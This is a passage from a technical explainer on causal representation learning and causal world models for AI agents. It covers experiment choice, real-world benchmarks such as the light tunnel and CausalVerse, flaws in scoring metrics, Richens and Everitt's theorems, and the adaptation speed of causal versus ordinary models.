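| Bounds on the number of experiments | Yes | Yes | The graph |
| ACE | Yes, and the graph too | Yes | The mechanisms |
| FOCUS | Yes | Yes | The graph and the strengths of its arrows |
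| Imitating an expert's experiments, in the tests above | Yes | Yes | How to experiment and use the results |
| Empowerment | No | No | Which outcomes its actions control |

An agent that doesn't know the variables can't list the possible graphs, so it can't calculate an experiment's expected gain over them. It can use a substitute such as causal curiosity, which rewards behaviours with simple outcomes. Its experiments also have to reveal the variables, which for linear systems takes at least one more single-target intervention in the worst case. If the agent calculates the gain over the wrong variables, it may stop experimenting too early. For example, the agent whose only cholesterol drug raised HDL would soon see no reason to run another test.

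Side effects make an action less informative and can also mislead the agent. In the earlier example with two equally likely graphs, the robot's sleeve might have a 50% chance of moving B whenever the robot sets A. B would then always move if A causes B, and would move half the time if B causes A, so the expected information gain would fall from 1 bit to 0.31 bits. A robot that knows about its sleeve will treat a movement of B as weak evidence, with odds of two to one that A causes B. If the robot doesn't know, it will be certain that A causes B whenever it sees B move, and it will be wrong in half of the trials where B actually causes A.

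Empowerment doesn't protect against this error. If the sleeve moved B every time, B would be just as controllable as if A caused it, and the robot would have no reason to practise a cleaner movement. A control run would help more, with the robot making the same arm movement but leaving A unchanged. If B sometimes moves anyway, the arm is affecting it directly. The robot would have to do this for each of its actions, so with eight variables it would probably need well over seven experiments.

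## Do the methods find the right variables outside their own simulations?

Even a robot that chose its experiments perfectly would need software to turn the resulting images into variables. Several methods, including CITRIS, do this well in their inventors' tests, but inventors usually generate their own test data, which tend to suit the method's assumptions. A fairer test needs data from another source, and the testers must know the true variables to check the results.

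### Marking the answers

The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true variable with a different learned one so that the average absolute correlation is as high as possible, and that average is the MCC. Suppose the true variables are the lamp's brightness and the blind's height, which vary independently. A learner that returns both in different units and in the wrong order still gets an MCC of 1, as it should. If it returns the pair rotated by 45 degrees, it gets 0.71, because each true variable has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each learned one.

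R², which measures how well the learned variables predict a true one, can miss this mixing. The rotated pair gets an R² of 1 if the prediction can use both learned variables, because adding them and dividing by √2 gives one of the true variables exactly. If the prediction can use only one, R² is 0.5. A high R² from all the learned variables together therefore shows that they contain the information about the true variable, but not that the learner has separated it from the other true variables.

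Researchers usually score a learned graph by its structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows that differ from the true graph. If the true graph is 1 → 2 → 3 and a method learns 1 → 2 ← 3, it has reversed one arrow. Some researchers count this as one error and others as two, since the correct arrow is missing and an incorrect one was added.

### A box with five settings

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge tested three methods on a physical device called a light tunnel. It is a long box with a lamp made of red, green and blue LEDs at one end. The light passes through two polarising filters that can turn, and a camera behind them takes pictures. Sensors measure the lamp's electric current, the angles of the filters, and the light at three points. The five true variables are the brightness of each colour and the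 angle of each filter, which the experimenters control.

The physics is simple. The filters let through light in proportion to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles, so turning one filter 60 degrees away from the other cuts the light to about a quarter of its level when they are aligned. Except in overexposed areas, pixel values rise almost linearly with the brightness of the LEDs. The images contain enough information to recover the five settings, because a small neural network trained on labelled images could read them from new images with an R² of 0.976.

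Gamella and colleagues ran each method on the real images and on a simulated copy, in which a program produced noise-free images and sensor readings from the same settings.

| Method | Score | Real tunnel | Simulated copy | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive | SHD | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS | Average R² for each setting, predicted from the learned variable assigned to it | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
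| CITRIS | Highest R² for any setting, predicted from a learned variable assigned to something else | 0.620 | 0.636 | Near 0 |

These are averages over five runs.

The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, learns to tell interventional images from passive ones. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 passive and 10,000 for each of five interventions that shifted the average of one setting. The experimenters drew the settings from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, as the method's theorem requires. They also fixed the number of arrows in the learned graph to the true number, which an agent would not know. With that number fixed, each misplaced arrow adds 2 to the SHD, so the method misplaced one arrow on the simulated copy and almost four on the real data. The five runs on real data also produced very different graphs.

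CITRIS received a sequence of images and the record of interventions it needs. Its score of 0.092 means the variable it assigned to a setting predicted almost none of that setting's variation. Variables it assigned elsewhere sometimes predicted much more of it.

The third method, by Yao and colleagues, compares two sets of measurements and tries to keep only what they have in common. The camera's images depend on all five settings, but the lamp's current and the light sensors in front of the second filter depend only on the three colours. Comparing the two sets should recover the colours and discard the angles. In one set of runs, the R² was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue, but it was still 0.32 and 0.64 for the two angles. Some of the R² for the angles was unavoidable because the settings were correlated, so the colours alone reveal something about the angles.

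The same method did much worse when one view was the camera and the other was a sensor that measured a filter's angle. It should have recovered that angle, but the R² was only about 0.38 for either filter, even though the sensor's reading is almost exactly proportional to the angle.

### Wrong assumptions or failed training?

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because its training never reaches the solution the theorem guarantees. The simulated copy helps distinguish these explanations. If a method works on the copy but fails on the real tunnel, something about the real images must be causing the failure.

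This happened with the contrastive method, whose implementation assumes that the same settings always produce the same image. The real lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, and the camera adds noise. The filter angles affect how strong some of this noise is, so it isn't simply an extra term added to a clean image. Gamella and colleagues tried 54 combinations of training settings, and none scored above 0.36, so poor tuning is probably not the cause. Noise seems the likely cause, though the copy also smooths away some fine detail, such as reflections from the filters' frames.

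The multiview method did about as badly on the noise-free copy, so noise can't explain its failure. Its network was also large enough, because the same network predicted the angles from the images with an R² of 0.993 when the researchers trained it with the right answers. The most likely explanation is that training without the answers missed the angles, which affect the images much less than the colours do.

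CITRIS also failed on both versions, but nobody knows why. Training for twice as long didn't help, and neither did telling the method which learned variables belonged to which setting. Gamella and colleagues suspect that one of its many interacting parts fails and makes the others perform worse. The failure on the copy doesn't rule out a wrong assumption, because both versions could violate the same one. A bug in the experimenters' code is less likely, since they first ran all three methods on data like those in the original papers.

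The experiment tests only some of the assumptions of causal representation learning. The light and the camera are real, but a computer program set the causal relations among the five settings. In the data for CITRIS, for example, the program made green depend on red and blue depend on green. The experiment can therefore show whether a method works with a real camera, but not whether causal relations in nature have the form the method requires. Gamella and colleagues add that failure is more informative than success, because a method that passed might still fail on a more complicated system. When choosing methods, they also favoured those with available code.

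Theory offers limited help when assumptions are only roughly true. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) studies this case, but its approximate results cover the hidden variables only as a group. It leaves approximate recovery of individual variables to future work.

Three later studies have used the light tunnel, but none tests whether a method can discover the five settings. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same data set to estimate how the red setting affects one of the light sensors. *CausalArena* (2026) tests methods on drawing the graph over the tunnel's variables. Both supply the variables. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses images, but it takes its image features from CLIP, a pretrained network.

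### The information is there but mixed up

Testing on one real device can't show how well methods work with many objects or with movement. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger test built from realistic simulations. Four of its 24 scenes show people in different rooms, ten show physical processes such as falling and colliding objects, five show robots and five show traffic. Each scene has between three and more than a hundred true variables, all of them known.

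Researchers tested four methods on images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, or light bending as it passes through a material. For comparison, they also trained a network on the right answers.

| Method | What it relies on | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answers | Labels for every variable | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | Differences between groups of images | 0.58 | 0.91 |
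| Contrastive learning | Telling matching images from other images | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | What different views have in common | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | Few dependencies between variables | 0.26 | 0.32 |

No method without labels reached an average MCC of 0.6, but three of the four had a high R². Their learned variables contained most of the information about the true variables, but in mixed form, like the rotated lamp and blind. This was expected of the multiview and contrastive learning methods, whose theory guarantees only the recovery of blocks of variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) found the same pattern, with contrastive learning having an R² of 0.92 but an MCC of 0.36 in one setting.

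The scenes also broke some of the methods' assumptions, so the low scores don't refute the theorems. If *n* variables differ between views, the sufficient change method needs at least 2*n* + 1 views. Three such variables would require seven views, but the data had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough views, the MCC clearly improved.

This method also depends on correct labels for the groups. In a test with the pictures of people, Chen and colleagues deliberately mislabelled which room each picture came from, and the R² fell to −6.8. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. A robot that lost track of which experiment had produced which images could mislabel its data in the same way.

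The results were worse for video. In a simulated scene of a robot at work indoors, five methods for recovering the variables had MCCs of 0.19 to 0.25 and R² of 0.62 to 0.65. In a scene of falling objects, the MCCs were similar and the R² was lower, at 0.49 to 0.59. Chen and colleagues think this was because the objects were smaller and their movements harder to see. One of them says in MBZUAI's *Causality meets reality* that the most surprising finding was the importance of object resolution. The simulations also lack the sensor noise of a real camera, and that noise may be why the contrastive method failed in the light tunnel.

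Mixed variables may be good enough for predicting what happens next, but they are a problem for a robot that has to change only one thing. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a knife. If one learned variable combines the positions of both, the robot can't use it to specify a movement of the cup alone.

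Zheng and colleagues propose a way to separate variables after a network has learned them up to a rotation. Their method searches for the rotation with the fewest links between variables and the pixels they affect. Suppose the lamp changes 60 pixels and the blind changes 40 others. The true variables then have 100 links in total. Each rotated variable mixes the lamp and the blind, so it affects all 100 pixels, and the rotated pair has 200 links. The method works if no two variables affect exactly the same pixels and their effects don't cancel out.

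The method improved the recovery of single variables in synthetic data and rendered images. But it needs a network whose output is already correct except for a rotation. The theorem that guarantees such a network assumes that the true variables are Gaussian and independent, whereas variables that cause one another are not independent.

### Good scores for bad variables

The scores can also be misleading. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and a related field. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine relied on R², and two used DCI, whose main component measures whether each learned variable is useful for predicting only one true variable. The researchers tested the scores on learned variables they had constructed by hand, so that they knew how good each set was, and found that every common score failed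 in at least one ordinary situation.

One of their cases resembles the mistake of measuring only total cholesterol. Two true variables have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, and the learner returns their sum twice. It has not separated them at all, and it has lost the difference between them. The correlation between each true variable and the sum is

√((1 + ρ)/2)

If the true variables are independent, these two pairs get an MCC of 0.71. With ρ = 0.5 the MCC is 0.87, and with ρ = 0.9 it is 0.97. The MCC rises because each true variable predicts the other better, and so correlates more strongly with the sum, not because the learner has improved. R² also rises, from 0.5 to 0.95, because the sum now predicts both variables well. These higher scores would not help an agent change one variable without changing the other.

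Correlated variables are normal in causal models, where one variable often causes another. MCC also misled in other situations:

| What the learner returns | MCC | What is wrong with the score |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten independent variables, and nothing else | 1 | It ignores the nine missing variables |
| The sine and cosine of each variable | About 0.85 | It penalises a learner that has separated every variable, because it pairs each variable with only one number |
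| Random noise, with half as many learned variables as samples | 0.83 | With so few samples, some correlations are high by chance |

R² would have detected the noise and the missing variables, but it can't distinguish separated variables from mixtures that keep all the information. It can also penalise a learner for omitting a redundant variable. For example, the voltage across a resistor equals current times resistance, so a learner that has found current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage. In a similar test, the program that calculated R² couldn't derive a missing variable from two others, so the learner's score fell. DCI scores were instead too high when there were many more learned variables than true ones. DCI's main component gave mixed variables a score of about 0.42 when there were 1.5 learned variables for each true one, and about 0.80 when there were ten.

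SHD can also favour the wrong method, because a method can keep its SHD low by drawing very few arrows. In *CausalArena*'s tests on the light tunnel, an established algorithm called GIES found 72% of the true arrows, but more than half of the arrows it drew were wrong, and its SHD was 71. Another method found none of the true arrows but had a better SHD of 57. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) still reports MCC, R² and SHD, but adds a measure that compares correct and false arrows at every possible cut-off.

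Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring random noise alongside every learned representation to show what chance alone would achieve. For large samples, they estimate that noise gets an MCC of at least roughly √(2 ln *m*/*n*), where *m* is the number of learned variables and *n* is the number of samples. With five learned variables and the 6,000 images in Gamella and colleagues' test set, this is about 0.02. The contrastive method's 0.285 on the real tunnel is therefore probably not pure chance, but it is still very weak. The 0.891 on the simulated copy may be somewhat inflated, because the five settings were correlated.

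## Must an agent that adapts to change have learned a causal model?

An agent rewarded only for good decisions may learn a causal model without these methods. Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain assumptions, it must have learned one if it still decides well when conditions change.

Richens and Everitt define an agent's *regret* as the best possible policy's average payoff minus the agent's own. They prove that if an agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of distribution shifts, its policy encodes an approximate causal model of its environment. For small regret, the errors in the model's probabilities grow at most in proportion to the regret, and an agent with no regret encodes the exact model. They also prove the converse, that anyone with a slightly inaccurate causal model can find policies with similarly small regret.

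### The shifts an agent has to handle

The theorem uses *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples are setting a variable to a constant, moving an object 10 cm to the left, and swapping "on" and "off". The variable may still depend on its usual causes after the intervention. If a lamp comes on 80% of the time when the room is dark, swapping its states makes it come on 20% of the time in the dark.

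Other soft interventions can require knowledge of the graph. For instance, making X depend on Y would create a loop if X already causes Y. Local interventions avoid this problem, so an observer can use them without assuming any of the causal structure the theorem is supposed to reveal.

A *mixture* of local interventions carries out each one with a certain probability. For example, adding random noise to an object's position is a mixture of moves of different sizes. The theorem requires the agent to have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including when the agent loses some of its usual observations.

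### Working out a probability from a decision

Suppose an agent decides whether to insure machines against two faults it can't see, a leak and a short circuit. Insurance costs 2 per machine and pays 3 for a leak and 4 for a short circuit. A third of the machines leak. Leaks cause short circuits, which occur in three quarters of leaking machines and a quarter of the others. An observer knows the price and payouts and sees the agent's decisions, but doesn't know these probabilities or which fault causes the other.

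The observer can work out how often a leak leads to a short circuit as follows:

1. Choose the shift to study, which here is putting a leak in every machine. The agent buys insurance.
2. Find a shift under which the agent would do the opposite. If no machine has either fault, insurance loses 2, so the agent declines it.
3. Mix the two. Tell the agent that a share q of the machines have a leak put in and the rest have no faults, and vary q. The agent starts to buy insurance when q reaches 1/3.
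4. At that point both decisions are equally good. If G is the average gain from insuring a machine with a leak put in, then (1/3) × G + (2/3) × (−2) = 0, so G = 4.
5. Insuring such a machine gains 3 − 2 = 1, plus 4 if it also has a short circuit. If p is the probability of a short circuit, then 1 + 4p = 4, so p = 3/4.

Three more mixtures reveal the rest of the model.

| Change to a share q of the machines | State of the other machines | q at which the agent switches | Average gain from insuring a changed machine | What the observer learns about the changed machines |
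|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put in a leak | No faults | 1/3 | 4 | 3/4 have a short circuit |
| Prevent leaks | Short circuit only | 2/3 | −1 | 1/4 have a short circuit |
| Put in a short circuit | No faults | 2/5 | 3 | 1/3 have a leak |
| Prevent short circuits | Short circuit only | 2/3 | −1 | 1/3 have a leak |

Changing the leaks affects the short circuits but not vice versa, so the arrow runs from leak to short circuit. The observer also has all the probabilities.

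An agent would lose money if it believed that short circuits cause leaks, when in fact leaks cause short circuits. In the passive records, 5/12 of all machines have short circuits, and the agent would expect that share to stay the same after a leak was put in. It would therefore wait until q reached 3/7 before buying insurance in the first mixture. Just below 3/7, it would give up an average gain of almost 0.57 per machine.

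The general proof handles more variables by starting with those that directly affect the payoff and working back through their causes. It recovers every variable that affects the payoff, including any that matter only because the agent uses them as evidence. The agent needn't know anything about the rest, such as a third fault that the insurance doesn't cover and that is unrelated to the other two.

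If the agent sometimes makes mistakes, the observer gets a range instead of an exact answer. With regret of up to 0.1 per machine, the agent could switch anywhere between q = 0.317 and q = 0.35 in the first mixture. The estimated probability of a short circuit would then be between 0.68 and 0.83. Halving the permitted regret narrows this range to 0.71 to 0.79. The observer may miss arrows whose effects are smaller than these errors, but can avoid drawing false ones by including only arrows that the errors can't explain.

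Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and an arrow between them. They set the permitted regret relative to the difference in average payoff between the two decisions before any shift. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of that difference, the procedure found the direction of the arrow in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulated by a program that calculated the best decision and chose at random whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. The results show that the procedure tolerates mistakes, but they don't show that training produces such agents.

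### What the assumptions do

Richens and Everitt's result assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. Buying insurance meets this condition because it doesn't change the machine, but repairing the machine would violate it. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version without it. That version covers agents such as a factory robot that moves around and changes the products it handles. The assumption is therefore no longer a serious objection to the result.

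The best decision must depend on the conditions. If the insurance were free, the agent could always buy it without knowing anything about leaks, and its decisions would reveal nothing.

The result holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if the probabilities and payoffs are drawn from a smooth distribution. In one such exception, humidity changes how widely repair costs vary but not their average, so an agent that cares only about average cost never needs to know about humidity. Exceptions may be more common in practice, because engineers often design systems so that some disturbance has no effect on average.

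Handling every local shift is much more demanding than handling only ordinary machines, for which an agent just needs to know that insurance gains 0.67 on average. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles some of the shifts to know part of the causal model. The theorem covers only shifts that are interventions on a fixed set of variables. It doesn't cover a new type of machine with a part the agent has never encountered, or a change in which machines get into the records.

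The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has happened. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder and requires at least the same knowledge.

Whether the agent can learn after the shift matters more. An agent could try buying and declining insurance for a while under each new set of conditions, then keep whichever worked better. Its final decisions would still let an observer calculate the causal model, but the agent would have needed no causal knowledge beforehand. The claim that an agent must already have learned a causal model therefore applies to agents that adapt without new trial and error. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients.

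Passive records of leaks and short circuits are consistent with either one causing the other. The theorem therefore implies that, without further assumptions, no method that trains an agent like this on those records alone can guarantee low regret under all the shifts.

### The variables are part of the set-up

Richens and Everitt assume that the environment has a true causal model over a given set of variables that includes all common causes. The observer needs the list of variables to extract the model, and the simulation supplied that list. The theorem doesn't explain how an agent could find variables in pixels.

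The choice of variables also affects which shifts count as local. In the earlier example of a cup on a platform, holding the cup at a fixed height is a local intervention on the cup's height B. If the variables are instead the platform's height A and the difference B − A, the same intervention makes B − A depend on A, so it is no longer local. The requirement to handle "all local shifts" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the variables.

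### Agents that pursue long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment, which their actions affect but whose rules stay fixed. The agent sees the complete state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same situation. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

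Suppose a robot's attempts to lift a cup succeed 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure can give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a green button and then succeed in at most k of 100 attempts, or press a red button and then succeed in more than k. The robot has to make all 100 attempts and can't fail on purpose, so its choice of button shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

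The observer repeats this with increasing values of k. With 100 attempts, a perfect agent switches from red to green at k = 70, the median number of successes, and the observer estimates the probability as (70 − 0.5)/100 = 0.695. Even an agent with a 50% failure rate would have to switch somewhere between k = 68 and k = 72. With only ten attempts, a perfect agent would switch at k = 7 and the estimate would be 0.65.

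For a transition with probability p and goals of depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201, because each attempt adds two sub-goals and pressing the button adds one. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.065, and four times as many attempts would halve this limit. An agent that can achieve long enough goals must therefore encode accurate probabilities, even if it often fails. It may still know little about rare events. For example, if a movement breaks the cup once in 1,000 attempts, an agent that treats this as impossible will make the right choices in goals with 100 attempts.

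However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is short-sighted, meaning it only pursues goals that it must achieve with its next action, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. If every action gives the same chance of lifting the cup, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

This condition avoids a weakness in an older result. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem allows the "model" to be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

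In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues extracted transition probabilities from agents with different amounts of training. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 after 500 steps of training to 0.034 after 10,000. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the extraction still worked. However, each agent planned with an explicit model of the environment. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour alone, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

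### A model of transitions is less than a causal model

A transition model gives the probability of each complete next state, given the current state and action. It need not show how the variables within that state affect each other. Suppose an agent can run a machine for a day or overhaul it, and a day's running leads to these results:

| State after a day's running | Probability |
|---|---|
| Leak and short circuit | 1/4 |
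| Leak only | 1/12 |
| Short circuit only | 1/6 |
| No faults | 1/2 |

The agent can use these numbers to plan when to overhaul the machine, whichever fault causes the other. Suppose somebody then fits a seal that prevents all leaks. The probability of a short circuit falls from 5/12 to 1/4 if leaks cause short circuits, but stays at 5/12 if short circuits cause leaks. The transition model doesn't distinguish these cases, and the agent had no reason to do so before the seal was fitted. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

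A transition model contains some causal information. For example, it can record that a leak today makes a short circuit tomorrow more likely. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that the extracted probabilities also approximate the effects of the agent's actions, provided that choosing an action counts as an intervention. But these probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If two ways of gripping a cup each succeed half the time, the model can't show whether a lift that failed with one grip would have succeeded with the other.

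### When the agent makes mistakes or can't see everything

Nayebi also replaces the limit on an agent's worst failure with a limit on its average failure, and allows the agent to choose at random. Limiting average failure is more realistic because a capable agent may still fail completely at a few tasks. The argument uses bets. If one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that always chooses the wrong side loses three quarters of the attainable success, so an agent that loses only 5% can choose the wrong side at most 1/15 of the time.

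The same argument shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a cup may be hidden behind a box. If someone put the cup there earlier, a robot that reaches behind the box will find it 90% of the time. If no one did, sensor errors will still make the robot appear to find it 10% of the time. The camera shows the same image in both cases, so a robot without memory has to bet the same way in both. If the cases are equally common, its average success rate is at least 44% below the best attainable. A robot that does much better must have kept track of the cup.

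An observer can tell from these bets which outcome the agent treats as more likely, but not how likely. To learn the probability, the observer can offer the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with different chances of winning. With ten lotteries, whose chances range from 5% to 95%, the typical error is at most 0.05 for an agent that always chooses correctly. But the observer may learn nothing from the robot's bets about objects that never affect them. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

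### Does the agent use the model?

An observer may be able to calculate a model from an agent's choices even if the agent never represents or uses one. The insurance agent, for instance, could store a list of shifts with the right decision for each. An observer could work out from the list that leaks cause short circuits, but the agent would only be looking up answers. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains.

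A list soon becomes impractical, however. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which might be left alone, set to yes, set to no, or reversed, an agent could face about a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures of them. A causal model in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 160 probabilities. An agent with limited memory therefore has a strong reason to store something more compact than a list, though neither theorem proves that it would store a causal graph.

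The objection also doesn't remove the limits on training. Even a list of correct decisions contains the direction of the causal arrow, so the agent must have got that direction from its training data or built-in assumptions.

To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. This is good evidence that the network used the representation, but it represented the state of a board, not a causal graph.

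Examining an agent's internals can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that their method could underestimate what an agent knows if the agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it.

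## Do learned causal models generalise better in experiments?

Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to agents that already make good decisions after a change. It doesn't show that building causal structure into a learner is a good way to produce such an agent, since an ordinary network with enough data might do as well. The argument for causal structure is that most changes affect only a few mechanisms, so a model that stores each mechanism separately should have little to relearn.

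### What a change leaves alone

In the earlier example, leaks cause short circuits in machines. A model with the arrow in the right direction and one with the arrow reversed each store three probabilities and fit the passive records equally well. Suppose cheaper pipes then raise the share of leaking machines from 1/3 to 2/3.

| Model | Stored probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks cause short circuits | Leak | 1/3 | 2/3 |
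| | Short circuit, if there is a leak | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| | Short circuit, if there is no leak | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Short circuits cause leaks | Short circuit | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| | Leak, if there is a short circuit | 3/5 | 6/7 |
| | Leak, if there is no short circuit | 1/7 | 2/5 |

The correct model has to relearn one number, and the reversed model has to relearn all three. The difference grows with the number of values each variable can take. If A causes B and each has ten possible values, specifying the probabilities of A takes nine numbers, because the tenth follows from the rest. Specifying the probabilities of B takes nine numbers for each value of A, or 90 in total. When only A's mechanism changes, the correct model has to relearn 9 numbers and the reversed model 99.

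A fair test of whether learned causal models generalise better should compare them with non-causal models of the same size, because a larger network might generalise better for other reasons. The experimenters also have to know which mechanisms changed. They should score a model that was given the true graph separately from one that had to learn it. Otherwise, a poor result could mean either that the graph doesn't help or that the model learned it incorrectly.

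### Which model adapts faster?

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tested the case with ten values. They trained a correct and a reversed model on plenty of data, changed the probabilities of A at random, and let both models adapt to new examples one at a time. Over 10,000 runs, the correct model typically adapted faster. Its lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and the two models eventually became equally accurate. Bengio and colleagues proposed finding the direction of an arrow by checking which model adapts faster after unlabelled changes.

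Counting parameters doesn't fully explain the result. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that the usual guarantees for gradient descent, the standard method of training, don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move:

average error after T examples ≤ (δ/c + cB²) / (2√T)

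Here δ is the squared distance between the old and new parameters, c sets the size of the training steps, and B limits how strongly one example can affect the parameters. B is the same for both models, so they differ mainly in δ. Le Priol and colleagues prove that if the intervention is on the cause and each variable has K values, δ is at least K times as large for the reversed model.

An intervention on the effect can reverse this advantage. Suppose a fault in the factory short-circuits 90% of machines, whether or not they leak. The table below gives distances in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is close to how these models store probabilities.

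| Change | δ for the correct model | δ for the reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks rise from 1/3 to 2/3 of machines | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Short circuits occur in 90% of machines, leaking or not | 12.1 | 8.8 |

After the factory fault, the correct model still has fewer numbers to change, but those numbers must change by more. Le Priol and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 20 values per variable. The correct model adapted faster than the reversed model after changes to the cause, but more slowly after changes to the effect. Its advantage in the first case was larger than its disadvantage in the second, so it adapted faster on average when both kinds of change were equally common.

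Even that result depended on how the researchers generated the systems. Their first method happened to leave a clue to the causal direction in the passive data. When they removed the clue, the correct model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. An agent that inferred causal directions from adaptation speed could therefore get them wrong if most of the changes it saw were to effects.

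### A fairer comparison with more variables

These studies compared the two possible directions of a single causal arrow, but the usual alternative to a causal model is a network that predicts each variable from all the others. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, tested such a network on simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables. Every model used one small network per variable, with the same architecture and number of parameters for its predictions. The models differed mainly in which other variables each network could use.

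| Model | What it uses to predict a variable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | All the other variables |
| Ordinary, trained to adapt quickly | All the other variables |
| Given the true graph | Its direct causes |
| Given the links without their directions | Its direct causes and direct effects |
| Given the reversed graph | Its direct effects |
| Learned graph | The causes it has inferred, partly from interventions |

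The researchers then intervened on one variable at a time, in ways the models had not seen, and measured how well each model predicted every variable from the rest. With little training data, the models with a true or learned causal graph predicted better than the ordinary ones. The advantage was larger in systems with more variables or fewer causal links. By 1,000 training samples, all the models had similar average scores.

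The model with information about the links but not their directions had the best average score in every setting. An effect is useful evidence of its cause as long as nobody has interfered with the effect. Open umbrellas, an example from Bengio and colleagues, are a good sign of rain. But if a shop opens all its umbrellas for a display, a model that relies on them will predict rain even when it's dry.

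The average hid this kind of failure. When Scherrer and colleagues looked only at predictions of the intervened variable's causes, the models that used effects sometimes failed badly, while the causal ones stayed accurate. In principle, a causal model can have both advantages. It can infer rain from umbrellas, and stop doing so when told that somebody opened the umbrellas. The causal models in this study couldn't do both, because they predicted each variable only from its causes.

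Scherrer and colleagues also let the models adapt to a few examples from each new situation. All the models with restricted inputs adapted much faster than the ordinary ones, but those with the correct causes were only slightly faster than the other restricted models. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from using fewer inputs rather than from having the correct causal directions.

The model that learned the graph did as well as the one given it once there was enough data, though this took longer when the true graph had many arrows. Unlike the model given the graph, it also needed data from interventions. The researchers supplied the variables in all these tests.

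### Agents that ignore irrelevant variables

An agent that plans ahead uses a model to predict how its actions will change the world. An ordinary model is "dense", meaning it predicts each variable's next value from the action and every current variable. With such a model, a robot that has only opened a door in the morning might use the clock on the wall to predict whether pushing the door will work.

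*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced CDL, a method that learns which variables and actions each variable's next value depends on and removes the other connections. The agent then keeps only the variables it can change and those that alter what its actions do. In two simulated environments, the learned model and the policies based on it generalised well to unseen states, and the smaller set of variables let the agent learn tasks from less data.

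CDL starts with named variables, so it doesn't have to find the door or the clock in an image. It also needs the agent to visit a wide range of states to expose the dependencies between variables, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that CDL keeps every variable the agent can control, even though many tasks involve only one or two. That paper's method also learns what the reward depends on, so it can choose a smaller set of variables for each task.

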